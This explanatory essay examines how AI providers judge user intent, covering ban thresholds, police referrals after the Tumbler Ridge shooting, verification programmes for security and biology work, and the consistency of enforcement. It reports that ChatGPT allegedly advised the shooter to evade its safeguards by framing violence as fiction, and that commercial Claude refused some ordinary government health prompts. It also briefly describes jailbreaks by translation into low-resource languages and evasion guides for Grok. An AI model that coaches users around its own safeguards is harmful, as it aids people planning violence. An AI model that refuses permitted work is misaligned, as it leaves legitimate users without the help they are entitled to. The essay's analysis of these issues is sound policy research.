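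Banning everyone flagged is worthwhile only if missing a misuser is at least about 5.3 times as bad as a wrongful ban. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful ban is likewise ten times as bad as a missed misuser, a provider would need to be at least 91% sure (10/11) that a user is a misuser before banning them.

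At the other extreme, helping someone build a biological weapon could be many thousands of times worse than a wrongful ban. Once *L* is more than 999 times *W*, the threshold drops below 0.1%, the base rate in the example. The formula would then justify banning people at random, without any flag. For dangers this large, restricting what the model will do for everyone makes more sense, because blocking an answer harms an innocent user much less than losing an account. Anthropic's broad blocks on biology questions follow this approach.

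The formula also does not specify whose losses count. A wrongly banned user may lose work and conversations, while the provider loses one subscription. A provider that considered only its own losses would set *W* close to zero, and almost any suspicion would then justify a ban.

The calculation so far depends on bans keeping misusers out. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, but its operator regained access within days, according to Anthropic. If half of all banned misusers came back, banning a guilty user would prevent only half of *L* on average. The threshold would rise to 1/(1 + 4.5), or 18%, and the flagged accounts would no longer meet it.

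A provider can also do something between banning users and ignoring them. Suppose that a warning costs an innocent user a twentieth as much as a ban and persuades half of all misusers to stop. Alternatively, suppose that a human reviewer checks every flagged account and judges nine in ten correctly, whether the user is guilty or innocent. If bans work, the possible responses to the 5,945 flagged accounts compare as follows:

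| Response | Innocent users banned | Flagged misusers still active | Total cost, in wrongful bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 950 | 8,550 |
| Ban everyone flagged | 4,995 | 0 | 4,995 |
| Warn everyone flagged | 0 | 475 | 4,525 |
| Check each account, then ban those judged guilty | 500 | 95 | 1,355, plus the reviewers' time |

Warning every flagged user is slightly better than banning them all. The option to warn also raises the threshold for a ban, which must now be better than a warning, not just better than doing nothing. Compared with a warning, a ban does 0.95 more harm to an innocent user and prevents 4.5 more harm from a guilty one. A ban is therefore better only when the chance of guilt is above 0.95/(0.95 + 4.5), or about 17%, and the chance that a flagged user is guilty is 16%.

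The human check makes a much bigger difference, reducing wrongful bans by 90%, and 63% of the people banned after review are guilty. If reviewers were right only 80% of the time, the total cost would be 2,709, and most of the people they banned would still be innocent.

These gains depend on the reviewers and the detector making different mistakes. If the same alarming words mislead both, the review adds little. A reviewer who knows that only about one flagged user in six is guilty has reason to look for innocent explanations. The UK Supreme Court similarly expected BP to look for them before concluding that its engineer had killed himself.

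### Reports to the police

People planning violent attacks are far rarer than ordinary misusers, so false alarms are an even greater problem when a provider considers calling the police. If ten people in a million were planning an attack, the detector in the example would flag nine or ten of them and about 5,000 others. Human reviewers would have to find the one flag in about 530 that was correct.

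On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (paNOW, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that an automated system had detected the account. Human reviewers considered both whether she had violated the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 for a violation but did not refer her because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

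ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the suspect's ChatGPT conversations described violent scenarios and that OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the authorities. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, which draws on the same newspaper, adds that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that represents plaintiffs, so its framing needs some caution. According to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026), the Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack.

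OpenAI could ban the account once it found that the owner had broken a rule. To call the police, it wanted evidence of a plan, which meant judging what she would do outside ChatGPT. A provider can be sure of a violation but unsure of a plan. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the ban had not kept her off the service. She had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed.

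In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) noted that the article did not describe its sources. If the Mother Jones article is accurate, the fictional framing could have made her purpose harder to recognise.

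OpenAI's earlier rule allowed a referral if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'*. The company still requires an imminent and credible risk, but is now more flexible about the evidence. Under the April 2026 statement, reviewers can find such a risk even if the user never discusses a target, method or time. Mental health and behavioural experts help them with difficult cases.

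O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria several months before the letter, and so before the attack. Under the newer criteria, it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting returning users and periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use for violence.

More flexible criteria should help OpenAI catch more real plans, but will probably also lead it to report more people who have none, such as novelists or people venting their anger. The April statement does not include the number of referrals, so readers cannot tell from it how much has changed. A referral lets the police check things a provider cannot see, such as previous incidents or access to guns, but a visit from armed officers could be much worse for an innocent user than losing an account.

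Canada is considering how much of this to put into law. Its government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that the bill's transparency duty requires companies to publish their policies and statistics, not to report incidents. Another law firm's guide, McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*, says they would have to describe how they escalate serious risks to the police and disclose how often they do so. The public would then learn how many referrals OpenAI makes, but OpenAI would still decide when a risk is serious enough to refer.

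As of early December 2026, the bill was before a parliamentary committee, and MediaPolicy.ca expected changes in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reported that the Canadian Civil Liberties Association worries platforms would suppress lawful expression to avoid fines. According to DLA Piper, administrative penalties could reach the greater of $10 million and 3% of global revenue, and criminal fines for the most serious offences could reach $20 million or 5%.

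In September 2026, British Columbia announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in California, alleging that the company failed to warn the police after flagging the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that OpenAI had declined to give the province her chat history. Attorney General Niki Sharma has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat report* (2026).

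If the province won its case, missing an attacker would become more expensive for AI companies, but reporting an innocent user would not. They would have a reason to call the police on weaker evidence.

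## Proving a legitimate purpose in advance

Some users can prove in advance who they are and what their work involves, so the provider doesn't have to guess what they want. In a verification programme, they submit evidence of their identity, profession or authorisation, and the provider loosens its safeguards for them. The main programmes cover cybersecurity and biology, where many requests are dual-use.

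### Security work at Anthropic and OpenAI

Since October 2026, Anthropic has divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. Customers on the free plan cannot apply to any of them.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | What Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether reported flaws are real | An identity or business check, a description of the work, and basic account security |
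| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw | The same, plus a record of offensive security work and stricter security controls |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks | The same controls and more, plus proof of authority to test such systems and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |

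For Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs only one public credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without one must have been in business for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ two certified testers and supply a recent client reference or redacted report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

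OpenAI launched its scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now calls the scheme Daybreak. Individuals can apply only for the Blue tier, which covers defensive work. They must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. The Red tier is for organisations and covers penetration testing and exploit development. Meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval at either tier. OpenAI also weighs the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

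Even approved users may not act with malicious intent. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier. OpenAI prohibits dual-use activity "carried out with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". A tester who has permission but plans to sell the results to criminals would therefore break OpenAI's rule because of their intent alone.

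### Refusals and removals

Each provider decides for itself whom to admit. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but its guide does not mention an appeal. In October, Anthropic said it might turn an organisation away if, among other reasons, its customers are mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies, or its legal environment would let someone compel it to share its access. An applicant can be honest about its purpose and still be rejected, because Anthropic also judges what others might do with the access.

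After approval, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can also remove a firm for using its access to serve customers without separate approval, even if the work is harmless. In an email published by Fintable (2026), Anthropic offers approved users a form for escalating suspected false positives and promises that its team will review the specific block.

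OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company reported that Anthropic had approved him instantly while OpenAI kept rejecting him. A support representative told him that OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals. The current guide, however, allows another attempt if the verification page offers one.

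Some approved users also lost access through no fault of their own. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user reported losing access to Daybreak without explanation a day after getting it. OpenAI has since acknowledged a technical fault in its verification process, apologised and told the affected individuals to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

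Organisations that join also take on more legal risk. OpenAI's participant terms in August 2026 treated false or outdated application information as a material breach. They allowed OpenAI to end access without a refund "in its sole discretion" and made the customer cover third-party claims from prohibited use, with no cap on the customer's liability.

### Biology

Biologists have less guidance on how to gain approval. Anthropic names a Life Sciences Verification Program in its usage policy, but IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described it in September as an invite-only trial without detailed public criteria. Approval for security work leaves the biology safeguards in place. Anthropic said in August, in *Expanding support for scientists*, that its Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development queries. By then it had enrolled the first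 participants in an access programme it was developing with the US government.

OpenAI is more open about what it requires from biologists. Its *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and show a research purpose "consistent with the applicant's institutional mission". OpenAI can then check the stated purpose against the institution's work. A question about viruses is more believable from a vaccine institute than from a company that does no biology. The requirement also leaves scientists without an institution little chance of getting access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some beneficial research.

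### Identity checks on ordinary accounts

Users who never apply for special access may also have to show identification. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a verification prompt may appear when someone uses certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. The user must show a physical government photo ID to Persona, an outside verification company, and sometimes take a live selfie. OpenAI also occasionally requires ID, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions.

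Anthropic has described the scope of its checks in different ways. When it updated its privacy policy in June 2026, employee Thariq Shihipar called the change an update to the appeals process. He said it affected only a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, TechCrunch (2026) reported. The help page, however, covers much more than appeals. SavvyMonk's *Anthropic Will Require Government ID From Some Claude Users Starting 8 July* (2026) points out that Anthropic has not published the behaviour that triggers a check, so users cannot know what might prompt one.

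Anthropic can still ban an account after the user passes the identity check. Anthropic's help page has an entry for users banned after verification, which mentions repeated violations among "a variety of reasons" and links to an appeal form. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* also lists being underage and having created the account from an unsupported location. An ID can show a user's age, but it is much weaker evidence of where they opened an account.

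### Reports from Russian passport holders

Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, and people there began reporting blocked accounts on 1 October 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). In its letters, Anthropic cited suspicious signals that pointed to a breach of its rules. One of the users was an executive at the Russian technology company Yandex, and another had paid $200 a month for more than a year.

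The later complaints are harder to explain by location. On 29 October, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported that users had lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. He said Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before suspending him. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) added that people with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia had described similar experiences.

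A user in Georgia shared a message saying that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of violations and that staff had confirmed the finding. Nobody has independently authenticated the message. If it is genuine, Anthropic relied on more than a passport, at least in that case.

Anthropic has confirmed that it checks some users' identities and that it may ban accounts after the check. As of 30 October, it had not publicly addressed the complaints or confirmed that nationality played any part in these suspensions. Its published guidance does not list Russian citizenship as a reason for suspension. The timing is suspicious, but the complaints come only from people who lost access, and Russian citizens who passed the check and kept their accounts had little reason to post. Some of those suspended may also have opened their accounts in Russia before moving.

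Another explanation is that Anthropic restricts some users because of their employer. On 11 November, Russian media reported that Anthropic would cut off employees of Russian companies the next day, even those working abroad. According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), the rule had applied since the previous year. In September 2025, Anthropic had extended its regional restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms from unsupported countries, wherever they operate. This rule might explain some suspensions, but a passport does not show who its holder works for. If Anthropic treated Russian passports as evidence of a Russian employer or address, it would wrongly suspend many people who have left Russia.

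### What verification proves

Users with verified identities are easier to hold responsible. A banned user will struggle to return under the same passport, and someone whose real name is on file has more to lose from committing a crime. Professional evidence shows that a person has the skills and job they claim. This makes an innocent explanation for a strange request much more likely, but it doesn't establish the purpose of any particular request.

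Suppose a tester at an approved firm has a bank's permission to attack its systems until Friday. If she runs the same attack on Monday to steal data, everything she proved in her application is still true. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but its guide does not ask them to submit each approval, so it relies on the organisation to keep its word and supervise its staff. This helps a tester whose signed letter is still in a client's office, because Anthropic has already accepted that the firm does authorised work.

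An attacker who stole a security firm's login would get the firm's looser safeguards, so both companies attach technical conditions to access. Anthropic makes organisations replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will also require sign-in methods that resist phishing. These measures protect against thieves, but not against a dishonest employee or a front company with genuine staff and a valid registration number.

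Providers therefore continue to monitor approved users. Anthropic normally requires them to let it retain their data so that it can detect misuse, but exempts some organisations. Since misuse should be rarer among approved users, reviewers should need more evidence before removing one. But a malicious user who gets approved can do more damage. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

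### A safe harbour for research on the models

Security programmes mainly help people who use a model to test other systems. Researchers who test the model itself often have to send prompts that the provider prohibits. The artist Reid Southen, for example, lost several Midjourney accounts while investigating whether its image generator reproduced film stills.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such research. More than 100 researchers and other experts signed an open letter supporting the idea.

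Longpre and his co-authors recognised that malicious users would also claim to be researchers. They suggested that companies let independent bodies such as universities vet participants, or give suspended researchers a fair and transparent appeal. Judging good faith would still partly mean judging intent, but a reviewer could examine conduct, such as whether the researcher reported the flaw responsibly and avoided harming others. Companies would also have less opportunity to exclude their critics.

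Anthropic has since created a narrower route. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, it invited experienced researchers to apply to look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many topics. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in 2025 that one researcher had received $25,000 for finding one. It also reported that Anthropic removes users who consistently try to jailbreak Claude. The bounty researchers differ from those users in having Anthropic's permission. A safe harbour would protect researchers who never asked for permission, including those whose findings the company might prefer not to see.

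OpenAI's participant terms also fall short of the proposal. They exempt "benign" research from the definition of cyber abuse, but OpenAI can still suspend a participant at its sole discretion. A legal safe harbour would reduce researchers' exposure to lawsuits, but these terms increase it by removing the cap on what a participating organisation may owe.

Researchers without authorisation must work out from the terms what they may do. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* compared the rules of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025, and concluded that researchers often have to guess and hope that the company reads the terms the same way. Anthropic had rules in all 15 of the study's general categories, while xAI had them in seven. The study used Anthropic's terms as its baseline, so Anthropic was bound to look thorough, but the gaps in the other companies'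 terms are still a problem. For example, only three of the five companies specifically prohibited compromising computer systems. A security researcher cannot safely assume that the other two allow it, because all five prohibit illegal activity and abuse of their platforms.

Specific rules can cause difficulties too. OpenAI prohibited predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from their personal traits or profiling, but a criminologist who wanted to show that a model makes biased predictions of this kind would have to ask it for them. The companies also change their terms at irregular intervals, so a study that complies when it starts may break the rules before it ends. The comparison analyzes only documents, so it shows where the terms are unclear but not how many researchers have lost accounts or abandoned projects as a result.

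### Who gets through

Critics can reasonably object that verification favours established institutions. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, concluded from early approvals that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published research, conference talks or a firm with customers. A talented beginner has none of these, and may need access to produce them. Even the route for small firms requires a year in business and two certified testers, so someone working alone cannot use it.

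OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for users in the Blue tier, and individuals cannot normally apply for the Red tier. An independent researcher who passes every check therefore gets no extra freedom with either model. Anthropic, by contrast, lets individuals with Defense Access use its latest cyber-capable models with adjusted safeguards. OpenAI has tried to reduce at least the financial barrier by inviting nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organisations to seek subsidies through *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

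The providers' main reply is that without these schemes, they would have to block the work for everyone. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that access should reach defenders broadly but "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Verification was clearly better than a permanent refusal for the AppSec Santa author, who had a request blocked in the morning, received approval about three hours later, and thought the original block was right.

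The reply is strongest for the most dangerous work. Few people need to write exploits for a power grid, a mistake could be disastrous, and those who do so legitimately usually belong to an organisation that can prove it. The reply is weaker for routine tasks, because a provider can also reduce mistaken blocks by improving its classifiers. An Anthropic update in August 2026 cut biology-related switches to a less capable model by roughly 85%, according to IntuitionLabs, and users did not have to prove anything to benefit. If providers relied on verification instead, inaccurate safeguards would mostly harm people without credentials.

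## Whether like cases are treated alike

A provider judges intent consistently if it reaches the same result in cases that are alike in every relevant respect. A provider can be consistent without being accurate. If it banned every novelist who asked about poisons, it would treat them all alike but nearly always be wrong about their intent. Consistency still matters to users because they can't plan around decisions that depend on luck, as they can around a strict rule.

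Similar cases may be treated differently in four ways. Two reviewers may judge the same account differently. A provider may treat similar users differently, for instance because they write in different languages. It may also treat the same conduct differently in March and in June. And a fictional scene that one company accepts may lead another to close the writer's account.

### One case, two reviewers

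No AI provider appears to publish how often its reviewers agree with each other, so the evidence comes from research. Ferrao and colleagues measured moderate agreement on difficult prompts, with a kappa of 0.55. That level of agreement has worse consequences for bans than it might seem.

Suppose two reviewers with that level of agreement examine the same 1,000 flagged accounts, and each judges 100 of them malicious. They would agree on about 92% of the accounts. But the second reviewer would clear about 40 of the 100 users whom the first wanted to ban. If κ is kappa and *p* is the share of accounts that each reviewer judges malicious, the chance that the second reviewer would clear a user whom the first condemned is

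(1 − κ)(1 − *p*)

which here is 0.45 × 0.9, or about 40%. If the reviewers judged half of the accounts malicious, it would be only 23%. At a given kappa, a ban therefore depends more on who opened the file when reviewers find few malicious users. Reviewers who can read an account's whole history should agree more often than people who see a single prompt, so the real figure may well be lower.

A model can be made to label the same text the same way every time, but details that shouldn't matter may still affect the label. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Francisco Eiras and colleagues tested models that judge whether other models' answers are harmful. Small changes, such as to an answer's style, increased the share of harmful answers that a judge missed, by up to 24 percentage points. These judges assessed answers, not users' purposes, but a provider that uses a model to judge purpose should expect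 similar problems. Running the same model again won't reveal them, because it will probably repeat the mistake.

### Language and dialect

People with the same purpose may express it in different dialects, and a reviewer who doesn't know a dialect may mistake a joke between friends for a threat. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The classifiers had learned this partly from people. Human labellers called fewer tweets in African American English offensive when they were told which dialect the tweets were probably in.

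Valentin Hofmann and colleagues came closer to the question of intent in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They asked language models to decide hypothetical criminal cases in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models convicted speakers of African American English more often than speakers of standard American English.

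With less common languages, a model can instead err by helping with harmful requests. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to help with 79% of the requests.

All of these models are now old, so the results can't be applied directly to current ones, and there is little newer evidence. Yong and other colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers for *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) and found that the field concentrated heavily on English and that the gap between English and other languages was growing. A provider may therefore know much less about its mistakes in Swahili than in English.

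### One provider over time

A provider can start treating the same request differently without changing its policy. After Anthropic updated its biology safeguards in August 2026, many researchers could presumably ask questions that the company had blocked in July, although neither their purposes nor the policy had changed.

A company's products can also conflict with its terms. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* points out that OpenAI's service terms describe its services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, and noted that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. Not all of these uses conflict with the terms, because a chatbot can explain a test result without diagnosing anyone. But a user who wants to know what a rash might be can't easily tell whether the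 product is meant for that question or the terms exclude it.

### Thirty policies, then five

Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) is the broadest comparison of providers' rules, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and listed every distinct use that at least one of them prohibited, 127 in all. Anthropic prohibited 69 of these uses, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, and the start-up Reka only 15. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 of the 30 policies, but weapons and surveillance in just seven each.

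The counts measure wording more than strictness. Klyman recorded a prohibition only if the policy used nearly the same language as the category. For example, nine policies had no explicit prohibition on child harm or child sexual abuse material, but a general ban on illegal content would have covered much of it.

Local law explains some of the variation. China required providers to act against illegal use, for example by warning users or suspending the service, and its 2024 guidance listed 31 risks, including subversion of state power. The EU's AI Act required companies to disclose their policies to regulators and to businesses that built on their models, but did not require them to enforce those policies.

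*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* compared five providers and found large differences between their terms. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had specific rules on weapons and on surveillance. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google specifically prohibited sexually explicit content, while OpenAI and xAI did not, so an erotic novelist faced different rules depending on the provider.

Providers agreed more on decisions with serious consequences for people, such as those about medical care, jobs or credit. In 2024, only eight of the 30 policies Klyman studied mentioned medical advice. By late 2025, four of the five providers had requirements for high-risk uses and largely agreed on what those uses were. The two studies used different samples and categories, so the difference may reflect the practices of large companies more than a trend across the industry. Anthropic has also added rules on problems that few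 providers would have anticipated in 2024, such as planting misleading websites for AI systems to draw on.

Klyman also found, and this is less out of date, that developers alone decided what was acceptable and rarely explained how they enforced their policies. Two companies with identical rules could therefore treat users very differently, and nobody could tell by comparing their policies.

### Grok and the promise to punish users

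In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X used xAI's Grok to undress and sexualise real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at at least 23,000. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this figure from a sample.

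X promised in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Yet researchers writing that month found that little had been done to stop the abuse.

The difficulty of judging intent doesn't explain this. Someone who asks a chatbot to undress a child in a photograph has made their purpose clear, and the rule against such images applies regardless of purpose. For images of adults, xAI might have had to consider whether the person pictured had consented, but it could still have acted first on the images of children.

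xAI announced technical restrictions on image generation later in January. In June, the magazine Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly. Some of the images may have been older than the restrictions, so the finding is better evidence that xAI failed to remove content than that it failed to suspend users.

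In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of generating child sexual abuse material with Grok. It was the company's first lawsuit against a user, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Henderson and Lemley had found no comparable suit by any model maker in 2025.

A single lawsuit is weak evidence that xAI enforces its terms consistently when users made thousands of images. To tell whether xAI treated this man like other offenders or made an example of him, the public would need to know how many accounts it suspended, how quickly, and for what.

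Others want to hold the company responsible for the tool itself. The British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). In November, two state attorneys general sued Elon Musk's companies over the decision to launch Grok without adequate safeguards (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). This approach helps with consistency because, if a safeguard reliably blocks an image for everyone, the provider doesn't have to decide which users to punish for making it.

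### Exceptions for governments

Some unequal treatment is deliberate. Under its usage policy, Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. An intelligence agency's contract might therefore allow it to use Claude to track someone without consent, which the policy forbids a private detective to do.

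It is sensible to consider an agency's legal powers when judging its purpose, much as one would consider a client's permission when judging a security tester's. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Few people would object to the agency getting answers that a stranger could not.

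But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to disclose which governments have exceptions or which prohibitions it has relaxed for them, so outsiders can't check whether two agencies with similar powers get similar terms. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in finding a large customer's safeguards adequate.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

According to the same court order, by January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the department refused to accept those limits.

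These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the Department had it. A monitoring tool recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI would make possible. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, answered that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", as Salcedo (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*.

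The two sides disagreed about who should judge the purpose of an operation. If the contract allows all lawful uses, an operation only has to be legal, and the Department's own lawyers judge that first. Under Anthropic's terms, someone also has to decide whether a particular search of Americans' data amounts to mass surveillance. That would usually have been the Department too, because Anthropic couldn't see what the Department was doing. Anthropic could have objected only if it learned of a breach some other way. The restrictions therefore gave Anthropic much less control than the veto over military operations that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it wanted.

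The Department made one argument that Anthropic wanted more than this. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company had claimed an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that its leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. By his account, Anthropic would have judged individual operations, but only those the contract otherwise prohibited. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

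Anthropic rejected the Department's demand on 26 February 2026. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic's refusal therefore did little to stop the Pentagon from buying AI elsewhere.

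The courts have since disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She accepted that the Department could choose another supplier, but did not accept that it could impose such broad penalties.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Department in a separate case under a different supply chain law. The majority found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also found no constitutional violation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit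 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, given its record in similar cases. The case was still open in late November.

Both rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier, so neither settles who should judge a customer's purpose. But the Department had also judged Anthropic's intent. In a memorandum, Michael called the company "a hostile party" that might tamper with its model during military operations. Lin found no articulable basis for expecting sabotage, and held that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before punishing it. A user banned on suspicion might make much the same complaint about Anthropic, but couldn't rely on the same constitutional right, which protects people and companies only against the government.

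### Which differences context can justify

A difference in treatment is easiest to defend when it follows from something that changes the likelihood of misuse, the damage it would do, or the user's authority to act. The disease agency's public role and a security tester's signed permission both qualify. Anthropic's rules for high-risk uses follow similar reasoning. An insurer using Claude needs a qualified person to review decisions to deny a claim, but generally not decisions to pay one in full, because the customer has little to lose from being paid.

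The choice of reviewer, the user's dialect and the publicity a case attracts all fail this test. Nationality usually fails too, since a passport is weak evidence of where someone lives or works. A government's legal authority, but not its bargaining power, can justify an exception. One way to tell which of the two led to an exception would be to ask whether Anthropic would offer the same terms to a smaller agency with the same legal authority and safeguards.

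Differences between providers need less justification. A company may prefer to run a stricter service than its competitors, and users who dislike its rules can go elsewhere. This argument is less convincing for someone who depends on a model with no close substitute.

Providers could test each of the four kinds of consistency with data that they already have or could easily collect:

| Comparison | What to measure |
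|---|---|
| One case judged twice | How often a second reviewer, who hasn't seen the first decision, reaches the same result on a random sample of cases |
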